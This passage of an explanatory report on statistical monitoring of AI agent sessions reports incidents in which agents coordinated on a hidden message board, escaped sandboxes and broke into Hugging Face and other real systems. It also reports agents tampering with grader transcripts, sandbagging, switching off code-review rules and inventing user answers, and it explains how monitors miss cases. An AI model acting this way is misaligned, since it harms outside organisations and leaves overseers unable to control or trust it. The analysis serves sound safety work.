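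The 0.1% also referred only to internal coding work. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) examined how much of OpenAI's agent traffic its monitoring covered up to July 21. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) puts their estimate at roughly 75% to 94% of the traffic they considered. At that coverage, 1.8 million to 7.5 million of every 30 million sessions would go unread.

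### How OpenAI detected the Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working in one of the less closely monitored areas. OpenAI had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding rather than on research work such as training and testing models. Ordinary security monitoring, which covers machines and networks but not what agents write, eventually exposed the agents.

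The first known message between the agents dates from May 12, when one of them could not reach a file it needed and left a note in shared storage asking others to upload it. Around May 26, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using these notes as a message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

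On June 27, a security tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic check for open network connections. Responders traced it to agents taking the cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this alert and the May observation among several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

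Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the storage service, and it went down. Another alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' access and rebuilt the service with new restrictions. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day the agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

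The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was affected.

On July 19, six days after the intrusion ended, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity by the storage service's accounts. This activity targeted OpenAI's own systems and was not part of the intrusion. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, when they still had no reason to connect the alert to Hugging Face.

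They found the connection on July 20, when they examined files the agents had stored in an outside account. The files included Hugging Face credentials. By the time OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's storage server and the same outside account.

The security tools raised three alerts in just over three weeks, and each one pointed to something real. But a monthly report would have listed one alert in June and two in July, and readers would have learned almost nothing from those counts. Even the responders, who could investigate each alert, did not understand the whole incident until they compared the alerts with other records.

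UK AISI has described a similar security alert during its own testing. It had accidentally set an impossible cybersecurity task, and a model tried so persistently to cheat that it triggered the alert. The attempt did no damage.

The agents' transcripts would have been much easier to interpret. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined them for METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Within a few hours of the first message on the main board on July 8, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over 1,000 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

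They did not hide this in their reasoning. "We've found other agents!" one wrote. A monitor with only a 10% chance of flagging each session would still have had a 99.5% chance of flagging at least one of the first 50, if its errors were independent.

But a monitor that waits for sessions to end might have flagged them too late. Many of the agents ran until early on July 12, when the attack on Hugging Face was already under way.

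OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and testing of frontier models. It estimates that the system it had in place by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate already knowing what the agents had done. Wijk and colleagues did not check it, because confirming OpenAI's claims was outside the scope of their investigation.

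A page would also have helped only if staff had then stopped the test, which they chose not to do on June 27, so the rules for responding to alerts may matter as much as the monitor. OpenAI has changed those rules. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor finds something concerning, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

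### The cost of reading everything

Wijk and colleagues spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits to study about 1,300 transcripts and the messages on the board, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, reading the provider's 10 million monthly sessions would cost about $3 billion.

Routine monitoring is much cheaper than an investigation because it reads each session only once or a few times. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens and that OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. At the higher limit, a model could read 1,300 transcripts of 3 million tokens each in about 10 minutes. Much of the $400,000 probably paid for rereading the same material with new questions.

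The provider's cost depends mostly on the length of the sessions. If its monitor costs $1 per million tokens, reading 10 million sessions of 20,000 tokens each would cost $200,000 a month, which a large company could easily afford. Reading the same number of agent sessions of 3 million tokens each would cost $30 million a month.

Using a cheap monitor first and sending only suspicious sessions to a more expensive one saves money. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before people: probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, and a further automated investigation. If each automated layer in such a system passed on 90% of the real cases it received, only 66% would reach a person.

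Human reviewers also have limited time. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models searched agents' logs for misbehavior and produced three false positives for every two real cases they caught, a precision of 40%. For catastrophes, which are far rarer, precision would be much lower.

Suppose the provider's monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, or 100,000 a month. A reviewer who spends 10 minutes on each and works 150 hours a month can read 900, so the provider would need about 110 reviewers. If the monitor flagged only one session in 30,000, as OpenAI's did at the moderate level, one reviewer could read all 333 in about 56 hours. But a small number of alerts can mean that the threshold is too strict and the monitor is missing real cases.

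False positives are also a privacy problem, because each one means a person reads a harmless conversation. OpenAI argues that showing reviewers only the suspicious sessions limits how much they see. Of the two monitors above, one would send them 100,000 sessions a month and the other 333. Reading 100,000 might be tolerable when they are coding sessions by a company's own employees, but not when they contain patients' records.

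The stored sessions also need protection, since tool outputs can contain passwords and other secrets. The monitoring system's credentials need protection too. On July 19, OpenAI's agents gained access to 956 stored secrets. Axios notes that these included credentials for the sensors of the security monitoring tool that had raised the alert less than three hours earlier.

### What automated readers miss

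Recall varies with the kind of misbehavior. In the study that OpenTools describes, GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task without doing it as intended. The models caught only 71% to 81% of sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately does worse than it can. All the sandbagging cases were synthetic, so recall for real ones could be quite different.

Measuring a monitor's recall requires real cases that were found without it. UK AISI tested a monitor for cheating on examples that people had identified by hand, but it still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. The examples people can find may also be the easiest for a model to detect. OpenAI had found no real cases in the most serious category, so a developer has to invent test cases for it. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness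 and limits are "poorly understood."

A second monitor helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of cases. Together they would miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 8% if the second missed 80% of the cases that the first missed.

An experiment on checking code suggests how this can happen. In assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting*, researchers gave AI agents rewritten software with one of the original checks removed, along with a log of the session that had supposedly written and approved it. When the log showed old and new code side by side, agents from three models restored the missing check in all 36 sessions. With a large real rewrite, agents from 12 models restored it in only 8 of 74 sessions. For one of the three checks removed from that rewrite, agents failed in all 23 sessions.

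These agents were looking for mistakes in code rather than misbehavior, and the samples are small. But if monitors fail in a similar way, several models reading the hospital session might give the same wrong answer.

The problem could be worse when a model monitors another copy of itself. Whatever leads the agent to think that deleting the records is reasonable might lead the monitor to agree, and a scheming model might not report a scheming copy. assay also cites research that found AI monitors were more inclined to trust their own earlier work than a teammate's. OpenAI has run several monitors on each session, including some older models. It still relies mainly on its most capable models, which are better at recognizing misbehavior but more closely related to the agents they monitor.

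A monitor also depends on an accurate record of what happened. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tampered, on a small scale, with about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, trying to fool the program that graded their test. According to OpenAI, none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors read. Transcripts are therefore most trustworthy when the provider records them where the agent can't access them.

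Investigators face the same limits as monitors. Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable." The classifier that sorted the message board's contents could not reliably distinguish attempts to trick the grader from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories. Someone who received only the resulting counts couldn't notice such a mistake.

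Frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to UK AISI (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder too (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). A provider therefore cannot assume that the recall it measured on one model will hold for the next. If a new model misbehaves as often as the old one but recall falls from 80% to 40%, the monitor will flag half as many real cases and the new model will look safer.

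## Choosing which sessions to read

Reading every session takes a lot of work, and the monitor may still miss the worst cases. A provider that knows what it is looking for can search for that instead. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed off (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

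Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. Four involved the same organization, so Anthropic counted three incidents. In every case, the model's task was to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found all three within a day of starting the review on July 23. The two organizations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

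An anomaly rate would not have revealed these six runs. The models' task was to break into a computer, so a classifier for cyberattacks would probably have flagged most of the 141,006 runs. The six differed because their targets were real, and nobody was counting how many runs had real targets.

Reading runs at random would probably have failed too. If K runs contain an incident and a reviewer reads a random share s of all runs, the chance of reading at least one of the K is about:

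1 − (1 − s)^K

With six such runs, a 1% sample has a 6% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, a reviewer would have to read 39% of the runs, or about 55,000. The reviewer would still have only a 13% chance of finding all three incidents, because two of them each occurred in only one run.

### What the first search missed

In September, Anthropic reported that the July review had been incomplete. The company had relied on a search by AI agents, which had missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents independently. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs.

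The missed transcripts were apparently not among the original 141,006 runs, which made up the sampling frame (the list from which a sample is drawn). If so, reading every run in that frame would not have found the January incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A random sample of 9.2 million transcripts would have had a 13% chance of including at least one of the seven runs, and about a one in two million chance of including all four incidents.

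The search covered all 481 million transcripts, so the remaining uncertainty is about its recall, the share of incidents it would find. It found all four known incidents, which shows with 95% confidence only that recall was above 47%. At 47%, it would probably have missed four or five more incidents. That bound is optimistic because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the search. The search would also have missed any harm that left no sign of internet access, such as an agent deleting records on a company's internal network.

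Anthropic could look back to January only because it had kept its test transcripts. If it had kept them for only 30 days, the retention period it requires for customers' traffic to its most capable models, it would have lost the transcripts of the April runs by the end of May.

Understanding the incidents took much longer than finding them. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because the models had called their targets part of a simulation. It later reran the models from selected points with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 hardly changed its behavior when given clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Permission mattered more for Claude Opus 4.7, which acted against a real company's system in 69% of reruns without a notice forbidding access and 23% with one.

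Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. A count of misalignment cases in the same sessions could therefore have been zero in July and three in September.

METR's investigation was to run for at least eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Its findings do not appear to be public as of early December 2026. METR has published a narrower document, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which is based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Nobody outside the company has published an independent count of the incidents.

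### Random and stratified samples

In the running example, one of the month's 10 million sessions is catastrophic. A reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. If all 10,000 are harmless, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the catastrophe rate, or about 3,000 catastrophes a month.

Random samples are much better for common problems. If 2% of sessions contain some mild failure, a random sample of 10,000 should contain about 200 of them and estimate the rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. A random sample can also reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to look for, if that failure is common enough.

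In stratified sampling, the provider divides sessions into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. To estimate the total number of events, it scales up what it finds in each group and adds the results:

estimated total = sum over groups of (sessions in the group × events found / sessions read)

Suppose agents have administrator rights in 100,000 of the 10 million sessions, and 90% of catastrophes happen in those sessions. If the provider reads only from this group, it can read a tenth of it and has a 9% chance of finding the month's catastrophe. That is 90 times the chance with a simple random sample of the same size.

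But this is a poor way to estimate the total, because it provides no information about the other 9.9 million sessions. For a rare event, the most precise estimate comes from dividing the reading among the groups in proportion to:

sessions in the group × √(event rate in the group)

This rule, called Neyman allocation, assigns about 2,300 of the 10,000 readings to sessions with administrator rights and 7,700 to the rest. The chance of finding the catastrophe then drops from 9% to 2%. A provider therefore has to decide whether it mainly wants to find catastrophes or to estimate how many there are.

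### Weighting what a targeted sample finds

Targeted sampling can go further by giving each session its own probability of selection, based on how likely or how severe a problem in it would be. The provider can still estimate the total if it records those probabilities. Each event it finds counts as one divided by the probability of selecting that session:

estimated total = sum over events found of (1 / probability of selection)

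This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and it works like the importance sampling that researchers use to study rare model outputs. Suppose the provider reads all 10,000 flagged sessions and 10,000 of the 9.99 million unflagged ones. Each catastrophe found in the flagged sessions counts as 1, and each one found in the unflagged sessions counts as 999.

The estimate is correct on average, but it can be far off in any particular month. If the classifier misses the hospital session, the provider will estimate zero catastrophes in about 998 of every 999 months, and 999 catastrophes in the remaining month. The method also requires every session to have some chance of being selected. The transcripts that Anthropic's first search overlooked had no chance, so no weighting can correct for their omission.

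How much targeting improves the chance of finding an event depends on the method of selection:

improvement over random reading = recall / share of sessions selected

If a classifier flags 0.1% of sessions and catches 90% of catastrophes, a flagged session is 900 times as likely as a random one to contain a catastrophe. Anthropic's initial scan selected 1.9% of transcripts, so its ratio was at most about 52. Sheahan found a much weaker signal in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The model was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its behavior in conversations where the user's mood got worse. If catastrophes followed the same pattern, reading 10,000 such conversations would have only about a 0.2% chance of finding the month's catastrophe.

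A weak signal can still be useful if it finds cases that a classifier would miss. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user made an ambiguous request for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, and the assistant supplied code that removed entire rows, without offering a backup. Nothing looked wrong until the user ran the code and complained that all their data was gone. This resembles the hospital case on a small scale. But the signal depends on the user returning to the conversation to complain, and a hospital administrator who discovers missing records might call the provider's support line instead.

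### Correcting an automated judge with a few human readings

People can read only a small share of sessions, while an AI judge can read all of them but makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. The judge labels every session 1 for a problem or 0 for none, and people label a random sample of the same sessions. The provider then corrects the judge's rate by the average difference between the labels:

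estimated rate = judge's rate on all sessions + average of (person's label − judge's label) in the sample

If the judge flags too many sessions, the average difference is negative and lowers the estimate. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method doesn't require separate figures for the judge's recall and false-positive rate. However, the sessions that people label have to be a random sample of the traffic the provider wants to measure. The method also treats people's labels as correct.

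The standard error is roughly √(d / n), where d is the share of sessions on which the judge and people disagree and n is the number of sessions that people read. Suppose 2% of sessions have a problem and people read 1,000. Without the judge, the standard error would be 0.44 percentage points. If the judge and people disagree on 0.2% of sessions, using the judge reduces it to 0.14 points. People would have to read almost 10,000 sessions to get the same precision without the judge.

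The correction doesn't help much for catastrophes. Suppose there is one catastrophe a month, the judge flags 10,000 harmless sessions a month, and people read 10,000 random sessions. They should find about 10 false positives, which gives the right correction on average, but the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3,200 catastrophes a month.

Having people read all 10,000 flagged sessions would work much better, because it would remove every false positive and leave uncertainty only about what the judge missed.

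### Estimating missed events

The direct way to estimate how many events a detector missed is to audit the sessions it did not flag. Suppose a detector correctly flags 180,000 cases of a common problem in a month. A reviewer reads 10,000 random unflagged sessions and finds 20 more cases. Scaled up to all unflagged sessions, this suggests that the detector missed about 20,000 cases, so its recall is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94%.

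The same audit provides almost no information about catastrophes. If the reviewer finds none in 10,000 unflagged sessions, the detector could still have missed about 3,000 catastrophes that month.

Auditors can concentrate on sessions that scored just below the threshold for a flag. They will find more missed cases per hour of reading this way when the detector scored those cases close to the threshold. This won't help with a session like the hospital's if the detector classed it as routine maintenance and scored it far below the threshold.

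Another approach comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many of the next catch have marks. A provider can do this with two detectors. If one finds A real cases, the other finds B, and both find M of the same cases, the capture–recapture estimate is:

estimated total = A × B / M

Suppose one detector finds 60 cases and another finds 50, with 30 cases found by both. The second detector found half of the first one's cases, so it probably found about half of all cases. Since it found 50, the estimated total is 100. The two detectors found 80 between them, so they missed an estimated 20.

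This reasoning requires the detectors to make independent errors, and the formula can estimate only the cases that they had a chance of finding. If there are another 100 cases that neither detector can recognize, all three counts stay the same, so the provider still estimates a total of 100 when the true number is 200.

Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and its later, broader search found the same three and one more. The formula estimates a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents, which suggests that none remain unfound. But Anthropic ran both searches and looked for internet access each time, so both could have missed a serious incident that didn't involve internet access.

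Detectors can also share errors because they process the same misleading text. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors, which review a model's chain of thought after a session, would have caught the incidents. They caught all but the one involving Claude Mythos 5, where the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Another monitor that reviews the same reasoning might well make the same mistake. The errors of a detector that checks only network connections would probably be more independent, because the reasoning would not be part of its input.

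Past incidents are valuable for testing detectors, but there are few of them. Claude Code's classifier for blocking dangerous agent actions would have stopped two of the three main incidents. With only three incidents, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 9% to 99%.

Capture–recapture doesn't work when there is only one catastrophe a month. If both detectors find it, the estimate is one, and if only one does, the formula divides by zero. In an audit, a reviewer who happened to pick a session with a new kind of failure might not recognize it, especially if the harm occurred outside the transcript. The hospital's own records would be a better check.

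### A study of 8,600 coding sessions

An August 2026 study applied these methods to a more common problem. The researchers examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and some from their own work. They looked for "overselling," in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and "monitor evasion," in which it weakens a check on its work without the user's permission.

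In one case of monitor evasion, a rule required another person to approve any change to a project's main code. The agent switched off the rule, added its own changes, and switched the rule back on. The changes then went live automatically. In a case of overselling, an agent asked a user 16 questions through a broken tool and got only blank answers. It invented the user's decisions and recorded them as real.

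An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, read each session and used detailed written instructions to decide whether the behavior was present, whether this was a close call, and whether the case was severe. A severe case had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into use. The researchers had another model draft the instructions, then edited them and tested them on 100 random sessions.

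Next, they used a second AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a skeptic. For each case that the judge called severe, it wrote the strongest argument that the behavior was absent, then decided whether to overturn the judgment. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again. This was a good way to reduce false positives, but because the skeptic saw only cases that the judge had called severe, the check could not reveal how many severe cases the judge had missed.

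The judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. With 8,600 independent sessions, sampling error alone would give the monitor evasion rate a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 2.2%. The real uncertainty is larger because one user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion cases. If that user's sessions were a small part of the dataset, leaving them out would lower the rate to about 1%.

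That user's projects had unusually explicit review rules, which may explain why agents broke so many. Many other sessions had no rules to evade. Dividing the number of violations by the number of sessions with a review rule would better measure the agents' behavior, but someone would have to find those rules in the transcripts.

The researchers also warned against comparing models. Each model had worked on a different, non-random set of tasks, so Simpson's paradox could make a better model look worse. A fair comparison would give every model the same tasks.

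Some cases were hard to judge even with the full transcript. The judge was worse at detecting when an agent had skipped a required step than when it had done something wrong. The researchers often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered without seeing the rest of the code. Some users also seemed content to let the agent skip checks, though they never said so.

### Five approaches on the running example

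The table below compares five ways to monitor a month with 10 million sessions and one catastrophe. We assume that the classifier has 90% recall and flags 10,000 sessions, and that human readers spend 10 minutes on each session and always recognize the catastrophe. We also assume that an AI model reads sessions of 20,000 tokens for $1 per million tokens. In the last row, people read one alert per 30,000 sessions, as in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

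A provider can combine these approaches. Reading the flagged sessions gives the best chance of finding a catastrophe for a given amount of reading, and reading a smaller random sample of unflagged ones checks the classifier's recall for common problems. Having an outside auditor pick the random sample in secret also discourages tampering.

| Approach | Chance of finding the catastrophe | Monthly reading | Privacy exposure | Main blind spot |
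|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate-only telemetry | None; the chance of an alarm rises from 5% to 5.1% | None | Very low: one total | Any increase much smaller than 250 flags |
| Differentially private rate, ε = 1 per session | None; the chance of an alarm rises by about the same amount | None | Lowest, with a formal guarantee | The same, plus single events on counters that normally read zero |
| Random sample of 10,000 | 0.1% | About 1,700 hours for people | People read 10,000 sessions, nearly all harmless | Almost all rare events |
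| All 10,000 flagged sessions | 90%, the classifier's recall | About 1,700 hours for people | People read 10,000 sessions, chosen because they look suspicious | Anything the classifier misses |
| Full automated review | The monitor's recall, which is unknown for the gravest cases | $200,000 for the AI model and about 56 hours for people | Software reads all 10 million sessions; people read about 333 | Anything the monitor misjudges or that leaves no trace in the session |
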